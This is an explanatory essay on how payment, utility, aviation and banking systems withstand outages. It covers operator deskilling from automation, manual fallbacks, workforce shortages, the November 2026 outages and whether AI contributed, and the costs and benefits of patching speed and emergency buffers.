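A short payment outage mostly delays spending, because few purchases have to happen on a particular day. Someone who can't buy shoes on Monday can buy them on Tuesday, and the shop loses little. But wages, rent and suppliers' bills have due dates, so an outage does more harm if it falls on one of them.

The settlement failure of February 2025 happened on a Thursday, the day before payday for many public employees, pensioners and welfare recipients. Reuters reported that it could have affected millions of people instead of thousands if it had happened or continued on the Friday.

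A simple calculation shows why longer outages are more likely to stop wages. If people are paid every P days and an outage lasts d days, the chance that it covers a given person's payday is roughly:

`d / P, up to a maximum of 1`

For someone paid monthly, a one-day outage has about a 1 in 30 chance of covering payday, and a week-long outage has about a 1 in 4 chance. For someone paid weekly, a one-day outage has a 1 in 7 chance, and a week-long outage is certain to cover payday. Many employers pay on the same date, so an outage could miss almost everyone's payday or affect millions of people's at once.

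Banks can hide a short delay by crediting a customer's account before the money arrives. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics, told Reuters that banks would have had to decide whether to do this if the February outage had lasted into Friday. Doing so would have meant lending on trust, as Irish publicans did when they cashed cheques in 1970. The risk is small if the money is due the next morning, but after several days a bank has to consider whether the payer, such as an employer, will still be able to pay.

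A longer outage becomes dangerous for businesses when they run out of cash. In a study of about 600,000 small US businesses in 2015, the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median firm had enough cash to cover 27 days of normal spending if its income stopped. A quarter had enough for less than 13 days. A firm with no other way to collect money might therefore have trouble paying staff and suppliers within two to four weeks of its payment processor failing.

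A longer outage becomes dangerous for a business when its cash runs out. If a firm's only payment processor fails, the firm can't collect money from customers but still has to pay its staff and suppliers from what it has in the bank. Tronco cites an International Monetary Fund warning that cyber incidents can leave companies short of funds and even threaten their solvency.

A national settlement outage would work differently, because firms could neither receive nor send money. Their cash would last longer, but employees and suppliers would go unpaid from the first due date. No recent national outage has lasted long enough to show how many days employees and suppliers would keep working without pay. The wait would be hardest for people with no savings, including many who depend on benefits. In Greece, an outage of less than a day delayed welfare payments.

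## Whether people can still run automated systems by hand

When remote controls failed during Spain's blackout, crews drove to substations and worked the switches by hand. During the euro settlement outage, banks submitted their most urgent payments one at a time. These manual fallbacks need people who know the work and have done it recently. Automation weakens this buffer more directly than any other because it reduces both the number of operators and the practice they get.

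### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than normal operation, but they have had less practice since the plant was automated.

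An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last correction.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. They also can't be expected to have watched closely beforehand, because people can't keep their attention on a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic controls can also hide a slow fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

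Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the manual skills of the first, who had often run the plant by hand before it was automated. A utility that copes well with failures in the first ten years after automating could therefore do much worse in the next ten.

Operators can maintain their manual skills by running the system by hand for part of each shift or by practising regularly on a simulator, though simulator practice can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. Automatic shutdown is simpler where a plant can stop cheaply and safely. Many factories can, but a waterworks has to restart before the water in its tanks runs out.

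### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was largely intact, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off.

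The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings did no better than the others.

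Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following along with the computer may preserve some skill. The study had only 16 pilots, so this is weak evidence. Nobody had tested them before they flew automated aircraft, so some of the errors may also have had nothing to do with automation. But an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months.

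If utility operators are similar, they will remember how to open a valve long after they become unsure which one to open. A drill that tests only whether they can open a valve would miss this problem.

### Taking over from the machine

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software prevented collisions by itself. For the other half, it highlighted aircraft that might collide and left the decision to the student. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

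Students with the more automated system were about as likely as the others to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they took 12.1 seconds longer. A delay that long matters a great deal on a power grid like Iberia's, which collapsed in less than 90 seconds, but hardly matters at a waterworks with hours of treated water in its tanks.

When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by about 43 per cent. Operators in a short-staffed control room would have a higher workload in any emergency. But the students were not licensed operators, and real control software fails far less often than one time in five, which would give operators less reason to stay alert.

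Professionals may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

That contradicted an analysis of 18 earlier studies, in which more automation improved routine work but worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the idea, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve had failed in the nuclear test while the software guiding the crews kept working. The nuclear study was also small, with eight crews in each condition, and the crews reported feeling more out of touch as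 automation increased.

The objection about the valve is convincing. Software that helps a crew deal with a broken valve can still leave the same crew worse off when the software itself breaks. Manual fallback is for software failures, which the nuclear experiment did not test. The 18 earlier studies did, but few of them used real operators, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in a working control room.

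Better displays can make taking over easier. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, they spent 18 minutes trying to keep a reactor from overheating while a colleague repaired the cooling system on site. Many alarms went off at once, and volunteers whose screens filtered out the less important ones were less likely to let the reactor get too hot. Filtering made little difference in two easier scenarios with fewer alarms. A filter that runs on the control system also wouldn't help if that system were down.

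### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the AI was on for some days and off for others, and the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it.

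The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier and more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, so the fall was mostly in less serious growths.

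A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. This table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
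|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small change.

Two differences between the studies may explain their apparently conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

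An operator whose software fails during a night shift is in the same position as the Polish doctors. If the Polish result is right, the operator would perform worst in the first hours, when mistakes may be hardest to undo. If the Norwegian result also applies, operators would improve again during a long outage. But both groups already knew how to do the job without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who never learned.

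### Plants that ran by hand

Ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. It disabled 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries, according to DNV's *Frontline Insights*. Hydro's own account, *2019*, reports that four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, though manual procedures made the work much more laborious. Staff took old manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees.

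The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts, had the worst losses. One of Hydro's largest plants, near Budapest, was offline when a Microsoft response team arrived. A week after the attack, Extruded Solutions was back at 70 to 80 per cent of normal output, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill.

Separating its office network from its factories before the attack helped Hydro sustain production, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Many plants therefore still had working machinery and mainly lacked their orders, schedules and records, which are easier to replace with pen and paper than the automatic control of a furnace or a chemical dose.

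In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The companies then operated without full remote control for months. They could do so because the switches still had manual controls and the crews were used to operating them. In September 2024, the waterworks in Arkansas City, Kansas, also switched to manual operation after a cyberattack and kept supplying safe water.

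Manual operation takes more people than automatic operation, and all these organisations still had enough. Suppose a waterworks has five operators and needs one on duty at all times, which means about 34 hours a week each. If running it by hand takes two on duty, each operator has to work 67 hours a week. They could probably manage that for a week or two, but not for three months. A small workforce, even a skilled one, can therefore run a system by hand only for a short time.

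Hydro's retired employees could help because they had worked before computers ran so much of the business. Twenty years after a plant automates, few people with that experience will be left to call.

### Who is left to take over

Joseph Kane and Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution reported in *Renewing the Water Workforce* (2018) that the median US water treatment operator was 46.4 years old, compared with 42.2 for all workers. The Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that about a third of operators could retire within ten years, but a third of any evenly aged workforce with 30-year careers is that close to retirement.

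The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of US water operators to fall by about 6 per cent between 2023 and 2033, partly because of automation. It still predicted roughly 10,000 openings a year in an occupation of about 130,000, or about one post in thirteen. Many openings are filled quickly, and a large city can usually spare someone while it recruits. But when one of a village plant's two operators leaves, only one person there still knows how to run it.

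Federal inspectors warned in 2020 that the waterworks in Jackson, Mississippi, had too few qualified operators. In late August 2022 the city's main plant failed after a flood, and about 150,000 people lost reliable running water. Broken pumps and years of underinvestment contributed along with the staff shortage, so better staffing alone might not have prevented the failure. Operators from other utilities came to help, and pressure returned within about a week. That quick recovery depended on other utilities having operators to spare, which they might not if they had all cut staff at once.

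In the power industry, the US Department of Energy warned in 2017 that a quarter of utility employees would be ready to retire within five years. There was no general staffing failure in those years, and control rooms kept operating through the pandemic. Retirements are predictable, so a utility can hire ahead of them if it has the money and still wants to fill the posts. The danger in a fast AI transition is that managers leave the posts empty because they expect software to do the work.

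Power companies may be better at keeping operators' skills up to date. Certified grid operators in North America need 140 to 200 hours of approved training every three years, some of it in simulations. US water operators must also keep studying to renew their licences, but each state sets its own rules, and classroom courses can count towards renewal. Bainbridge argued that people remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it. Rebuilding a lost workforce takes much longer than keeping one in practice, as the Federal Aviation Administration found after it dismissed its striking controllers in 1981.

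### AI in place of missing operators

The opposing view is that AI can make up for the people it replaces. It could advise a junior operator on a night shift, record what retiring engineers know and find faults faster than a crew inspecting by hand. If so, a utility with fewer experts could be safer than it is today.

Grid control rooms have only begun to use AI decision aids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one of the first, GridOptions, which suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. Operators still make every decision and use the tool to supplement their own expertise.

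AI may be better used for training. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes AI assistants that would run grid simulations for newcomers and explain the software, because busy experts have little time to teach. This could ease the shortage of instructors that slowed the controllers' recovery, but the proposal has no measured results.

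Stronger evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI trained on past conversations. Agents with the AI resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and novices gained most. When the AI went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it. They had apparently learned from it, which is the opposite of what the Polish study found. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI gave novices advice they could read and reuse, whereas the Polish doctors already had the skill and could let the AI do some of the looking.

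Automation has already sped up some repairs. EPB, the electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, estimated that automatic switches let it finish restoring power up to 17 hours sooner after a storm in July 2012. Crews still had to repair the lines, but they spent less time looking for damage because the switches had isolated the damaged sections. The switches followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI, but they reduced the need for scarce staff in an emergency.

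Whether AI is a good substitute depends on what a utility has lost. If operators have resigned or fallen ill but the power and data links still work, a capable assistant could help the remaining staff do much more. If a cyberattack or long blackout has stopped the control system, an assistant in a distant data centre may also be unreachable. A utility could keep a copy of the assistant on a separate computer with its own battery, along with the plant's manuals and drawings. This would be more useful than paper files alone, provided someone on site could judge the assistant's advice and carry it out.

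## The outages of November 2026 and the pace of software change

Operators will need their manual skills more often if organisations change their software faster than they can test it. Some people saw six major outages at American organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026 as a sign that this had begun. Most of the outages followed a change that the organisation or its contractor had made. The US homeland security secretary suggested on television that AI was behind the outages, but the public explanations do not show that AI made any of those changes.

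### Six outages in six days

The dates and causes in this table come mainly from *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026), and the length of the flight stop comes from *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services in 74 countries and territories, for nearly 24 hours | A software bug introduced in July |
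| 13 November | Workday | Staff systems at more than 10,000 companies | An unintended link between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departures across the United States, for more than four hours | A flood of data from a new router |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures, because pilots could not get final aircraft weights | A technology fault |
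| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logins and payments, for much of the day | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services | An internal update |

Microsoft's bug had been in place for more than three months before it did visible harm. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft said the failure also involved a rise in network traffic and a cut in server capacity. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in Microsoft's test labs. A team that tested the July update in the lab and then watched it closely for a week might have found nothing wrong.

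Workday's customers use its software to run payroll, record working hours and approve leave. The outage affected employers as large as Walmart and Target, according to Hindustan Times' *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (2026). It fell on a Friday just before the middle of the month, when many Americans are paid. Employers normally send payroll to the bank a day or two ahead, so most of that day's wages were probably already on their way, and an outage two days earlier could have done more harm.

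During JPMorgan Chase's outage, people at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also reported delays on transactions that involved Chase. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly 5,000 complaints about Chase. That count is a poor measure of how many people the outage affected, because most customers who can't log in never report it there. Shoppers who lost Apple Pay the next day could still use a plastic card if they were carrying one.

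United had aircraft, crews and fuel, but pilots need to know an aircraft's weight before they take off. Like Ford's sensors, the weight data costs little, but a much more expensive operation can stop without it.

### How a router in Arkansas stopped US flights

Air traffic controllers receive radar images and talk to pilots over a telecommunications network that combines new and decades-old equipment. L3Harris, the FAA's main contractor for the network, is replacing the network's copper wires with fibre-optic lines and had completed more than 70 per cent of the planned switch by November. Each new line needs a router that can translate between the old equipment and the new.

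FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December how one router installation went wrong, according to Salina Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026). Technicians first tried to install the router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and failed. A technician tried again on 13 November, but the router had trouble configuring itself because the main fibre line had an undetected fault. The technician forced the installation through, and the router began to flood the network with messages over a backup copper line.

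The FAA counted about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Its older routers could not handle that load, though modern equipment probably could have. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, radar and radio signals started to cut in and out at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. At times the trouble affected both the primary and the backup lines, so controllers could not rely on either. The FAA stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

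L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers. Because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, some passengers waited much longer than the network took to recover, as Spain's rail passengers did after the blackout.

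#### What the December hearings added

Three explanations of the flood were circulating by the start of December, each from someone with a reason to prefer it. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said that a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made it worse. CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) reports that the FAA had not independently confirmed this. The next day, Bedford blamed a "bad installation", which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as the preliminary root cause.

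On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network well enough. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy also admitted the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation, but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs.

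The explanations may all be partly right. A faulty line could have kept the router from configuring itself, the forced installation could have left it with the wrong settings, and older routers of another make could have failed to handle the result. The parties disagree mostly about whose job it was to prevent this. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, expects lawsuits and thinks nobody wants to take responsibility before then. The administration also has a reason to stress the age of the network, since Duffy nearly doubled the department's funding request to $50 billion after the ground stop.

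L3Harris said it had asked the maker of the malfunctioning routers to change their software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new Juniper routers, said nobody had asked it to. Both statements could be true if L3Harris had asked Cisco, which made the older routers.

Officials pointed out that technicians had installed the same Juniper devices at least 68 times without any problems. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one installation in 50 caused a flood, the chance of 68 in a row without one would be:

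`0.98^68 ≈ 0.25`

A procedure that dangerous would therefore have a clean record about a quarter of the time. Besides the new router in El Dorado, another that was only a few weeks old had malfunctioned in Texas.

After the outage, the FAA turned off the flood-causing function on more than 60 other Juniper routers and paused new installations. It had not announced a restart by 2 December, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. A pause prevents a repeat of this failure but keeps old copper lines in use longer. Bedford told Congress that the existing network "breaks every day" somewhere in the country, usually without disrupting flights because there is a backup.

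Backups contributed to outages on 13 November. In Arkansas the flood travelled over a backup line, and Workday traced its outage to a disaster-recovery system. A backup connected to the system it protects can also pass on faults, so a utility that counts its backups without checking what they connect to may have less protection than it thinks.

Staffing also played some part in the ground stop. When senators asked why the FAA had not supervised L3Harris more closely, Duffy replied that the work needs specialists, who are hard to hire. The FAA could pay a contractor to install its routers, but it still needed its own staff who could judge the contractor's work.

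### Was AI partly responsible?

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News on the evening of 16 November that "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, was behind the failures. He was repeating a theory from a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name. The contact thought that programs which write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems that can't keep up. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

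Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote the next day that AI appeared to be partly responsible. He told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition" as Mullin's contact and doubted that the organisations were being fully candid. There is some reason for that doubt, because the explanations of the ground stop differ widely and a lot of money depends on them. But a company could be hiding carelessness, an ignored warning or a missed test just as easily as the use of AI, so a lack of candour isn't evidence for Marcus's explanation over the others.

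The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave a cause that did not involve AI. The FAA said it had no indication of a cyberattack, and Chase said there was no evidence of one, which leaves open who or what wrote the software. Microsoft said its outage was unrelated to AI agents. This seems to rule out an agent triggering the November failure, but it is less clear that it also covers how Microsoft's programmers produced the faulty code in July.

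AI could have contributed in several ways, and each would leave different records:

| Possible role for AI | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the faulty code | The code's version history, with the author of each edit |
| An AI agent took the action that set off the outage | Logs of the commands that people and programs gave that day |
| AI found a flaw, and staff hurried to repair it | The request for the change, and the dates and results of its tests |
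| AI tools overloaded the system | Traffic records that separate AI tools from other users |

Marcus suggested that outside researchers could investigate using public logs. That might work for traffic, but a bank's version history and test results are private, so the investigator would need the power to demand them. That could be a bank regulator or, for the FAA, the inspector general.

To show that AI had made outages more likely, investigators would need to compare how often AI's changes and people's changes fail on work of similar difficulty. The version history alone would not be enough. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code and makes mistakes exactly as often as the company's programmers. About 80 per cent of the bugs would then be in AI's code, so the version history would usually list AI as the author of the faulty line.

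#### Could six outages in a week be a coincidence?

Some of the suspicion comes from the timing. Whether the timing is surprising depends on how common such outages normally are. If they happen independently and at random, the chance of at least six in a week is:

`P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24 + m⁵/120)`

Here m is the average number of outages of this size per week, and e is about 2.718. If m is two, P is about 1.7 per cent, and a week like this one would occur roughly every 14 months. If m is one, P is about 0.06 per cent, and such a week would occur roughly every 32 years.

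Those averages are hard to choose between because nobody has agreed what counts. An outage that delayed United's flights for part of a Monday might have got little attention in a normal week, but journalists were looking for failures by then. Kerravala, who writes about the technology industry, concluded that the outages were unrelated as far as anyone could tell. The public explanations support that. A count of large outages over several years would be a better test than one memorable week.

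#### AI and rapid change are different explanations

The evidence that changes to systems caused the outages is much better than the evidence that AI did. Microsoft blamed a bug from July, Apple blamed an update, and the FAA's trouble started with a new router. An FBI official cited by Lichtenberg traced the Chase outage to software the bank had released earlier the same day. These cases account for four of the six outages. Workday's unintended link may also have come from a change, though the company's explanation does not give a date.

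The ground stop is the clearest example of a change that went wrong without AI. A technician installed a device by hand on a line with a hidden fault, during a programme to replace copper wire. Mullin's comparison to a house where changing one thing affects everything else fits this failure better than it fits a runaway AI. Lichtenberg notes that it closely resembles Perrow's theory of accidents in tightly coupled systems.

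Software engineers have known for decades that many outages follow changes, so four such cases do not show that software is now changing too fast. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes many of the failures to patching flaws that AI had found, which would connect AI to the outages even if people had written every line of the patches. But none of the explanations that Kerravala and Lichtenberg collected mentions such a flaw, and the router problem in Arkansas plainly had a different cause.

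### What happens to failures when changes double

AI lets programmers make more changes, and that could increase outages even if the quality of each change stayed the same. The relationship is simple:

`expected failures = number of changes × chance that a change fails`

A company that makes 1,000 changes a month, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing an outage, can expect two outages a month. If it makes 2,000 changes and the chance stays at 0.2 per cent, it can expect four. Its chance of a month with no outages falls from about 14 per cent to 2 per cent. To stay at two outages a month, it would have to halve the chance that each change causes one.

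As outages become more frequent, overlaps between them increase even faster. Suppose each outage lasts ten hours and they start at random. With two a month, two outages would overlap about once every 18 months. With four a month, this would happen about once every four and a half months, so doubling the number of outages quadruples the number of overlaps. Overlaps matter for essential services because the same few engineers often have to repair everything, and because a customer's fallback may be down when it is needed.

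*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) tested part of this by following 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good news about quality, but if the share stays the same, twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals. If the company reversed 2 per cent of changes, for example, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 would raise the number of reversals from 20 to 40.

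Reversals are only a rough guide to outages. Programmers reverse many changes that never harmed a customer, and they repair some harmful ones with another change instead. A bug like Microsoft's, which lay dormant for months, might not show up in a study that ended before the fault appeared. The developers may also have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, in which case twice as many changes would carry less than twice the risk. A company that orders its developers to double their number of changes is also unusual.

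Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Most users encounter new code only when a company releases it. If failures rise in proportion to releases, they would increase by 30 per cent rather than by up to 180.

But each release may now contain more work. At the upper end of the estimate, coding activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release involves about 2.2 times as much activity. If the risk of failure per release grows in proportion, total failures would rise by 180 per cent. The actual rise is probably between 30 and 180 per cent, since some of the extra work may go into tests or into code that the company throws away. Downloads did not rise in proportion either, which suggests that much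 of the additional software has few users and could fail without much harm.

Neither study measured outages at banks, utilities or transport networks. These organisations usually have stricter approval for changes than ordinary software companies, so the increase may reach them later and be smaller. It can still reach them through their suppliers. On 13 November, thousands of companies lost their payroll systems without changing anything themselves.

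### The repair race in finance

A bank has less control over the pace of its security repairs. When someone discovers a flaw in software that the bank uses, the supplier issues a patch, and the bank has to install it before criminals exploit the flaw. AI can find flaws faster than people can, so suppliers have more patches to issue, and criminals with similar tools may need less time to exploit the flaws a bank has not yet repaired.

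Both delay and haste have done serious damage. In 2017 intruders stole personal data on some 147 million people from the US credit-reporting company Equifax, which had failed to install a patch released about two months before they got in. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks, airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later.

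A hypothetical bank can install a patch after one day of testing or after ten. An outage would cost it $10 million and a successful attack $100 million.

| | After 1 day | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patch causes an outage | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost of an outage | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost of an attack, at 1 in 10,000 a day | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total with slower attackers** | **$210,000** | **$150,000** |
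| Expected cost of an attack, at 1 in 1,000 a day | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total with faster attackers** | **$300,000** | **$1,050,000** |

With slower attackers, the bank should install the patch after ten days. If AI makes an attack ten times as likely on any given day, the bank should install it after one day and accept four times the risk of an outage. That would be sensible, but its customers would lose service more often. If AI also doubled the number of patches from 100 to 200 a year, the bank could expect patching to cause four outages a year instead of one every two years.

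AI might also make one day of testing as good as ten used to be, by writing tests and running them overnight. The bank could then patch quickly without the extra outages. This is easier for modern software than for an old settlement system whose behaviour only a few engineers understand, and such systems are common in finance.

Haste at one bank also affects the others, because banks buy much of their software from the same suppliers. When some banks take two days to install a patch and others take ten, the early ones find the faults and the rest can wait for a corrected version. If every bank installs it on the first day, a bad patch reaches all of them before anyone can warn the others. That would be a common-mode failure, and a customer who normally turned to a second bank might find it down as well.

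In 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a paper on the risks; the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the largest economies, sent a letter about them; and the European Systemic Risk Board issued a warning. None of the three can order a bank to change how it tests or installs software, though national supervisors can. In Liu's terms, a letter or a warning comes before the substantive response, so the institutional lag has not ended.

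A supervisor that does write a rule will find it hard to set a deadline for patches, because shortening it reduces the risk of attacks but increases the risk of outages. The bank also needs engineers who can test a patch in a day and remove it within minutes if it fails, but US companies have been hiring fewer of the young programmers who would learn to do that.

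## Which buffers work and what they cost

Finland stores enough grain for nine months of normal consumption and enough fuel for at least five. But the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) identifies the backup systems of waterworks and the reliability of grocery shops as weak points. Stored grain does little for a family whose local shop can't run its tills. A buffer helps only if it keeps the system that would fail first running for longer, and even then it may cost more than it saves.

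### When a buffer pays for itself

A buffer pays if the yearly chance of the shock, multiplied by the loss the buffer would avoid, exceeds its yearly cost:

`p × L > C`

For example, a waterworks could pay six reserve operators to stay ready to run it by hand. These figures are illustrative:

| | |
|---|---|
| People served | 50,000 |
| Yearly cost of the reserve (C) | $50,000 |
| Yearly chance of a long failure of the automatic controls (p) | 2% |
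| Days without safe water if the controls fail | 5 without the reserve, 1 with it |
| Loss to the water company | $250,000 a day |
| Loss to residents and other businesses | $2.5 million a day |

The reserve would avoid four days of losses, which come to $1 million for the company. Two per cent of that is $20,000, so a manager who looked only at the company's accounts would not spend $50,000 on the reserve. The company and the town together would avoid $11 million in losses, and 2 per cent of that is $220,000, more than four times the reserve's cost.

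The chance of the shock is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, so it can be easier to start with the break-even probability, which is C divided by L. The company's buffer breaks even at one failure in 20 years, and the town's at about one in 220 years. The town's buffer is therefore worth its cost whether the true figure is once in 50 years or once in 100.

Buffers can also fail. If the reserve operators ran the plant only half the times they were needed, the expected saving would halve to $110,000. This reserve would still be worthwhile for the town, but one with a narrower margin would not.

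In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI to widen the gap between what is good for a company and what is good for everyone else. Researchers who studied infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 called this gap a "security externality", meaning that one firm's choices leave others exposed. For instance, a company that gives an AI agent too much access to its systems may also endanger its customers and suppliers.

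Jackson adds that firms may not protect themselves if they expect a careless neighbour to pass on the damage anyway. A bakery gains little from a generator if the mill that supplies its flour has none, and the mill's owner may think the same about the bakery.

A regulator could either require the waterworks to keep the reserve or pay at least $30,000 a year towards it. The company would also just break even on keeping the reserve if it were liable for 15 per cent of the town's losses.

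### Stocks of food and fuel

Finland and Switzerland both have long experience of emergency stocks, but they organise them differently.

| | Finland | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | 9 months of food grain, at least 5 months of fuel | Targets of about 4.5 months for petrol and diesel, 3 months for aviation fuel |
| Who holds the stock | The state and companies | Mostly private companies |
| Who pays | Mainly electricity users, through a fee | Importers, who pass the cost on to customers |
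| Examples of use | Protective masks in 2020 | Fuel in 2018, fertiliser in 2021–22, strong painkillers in 2023 |

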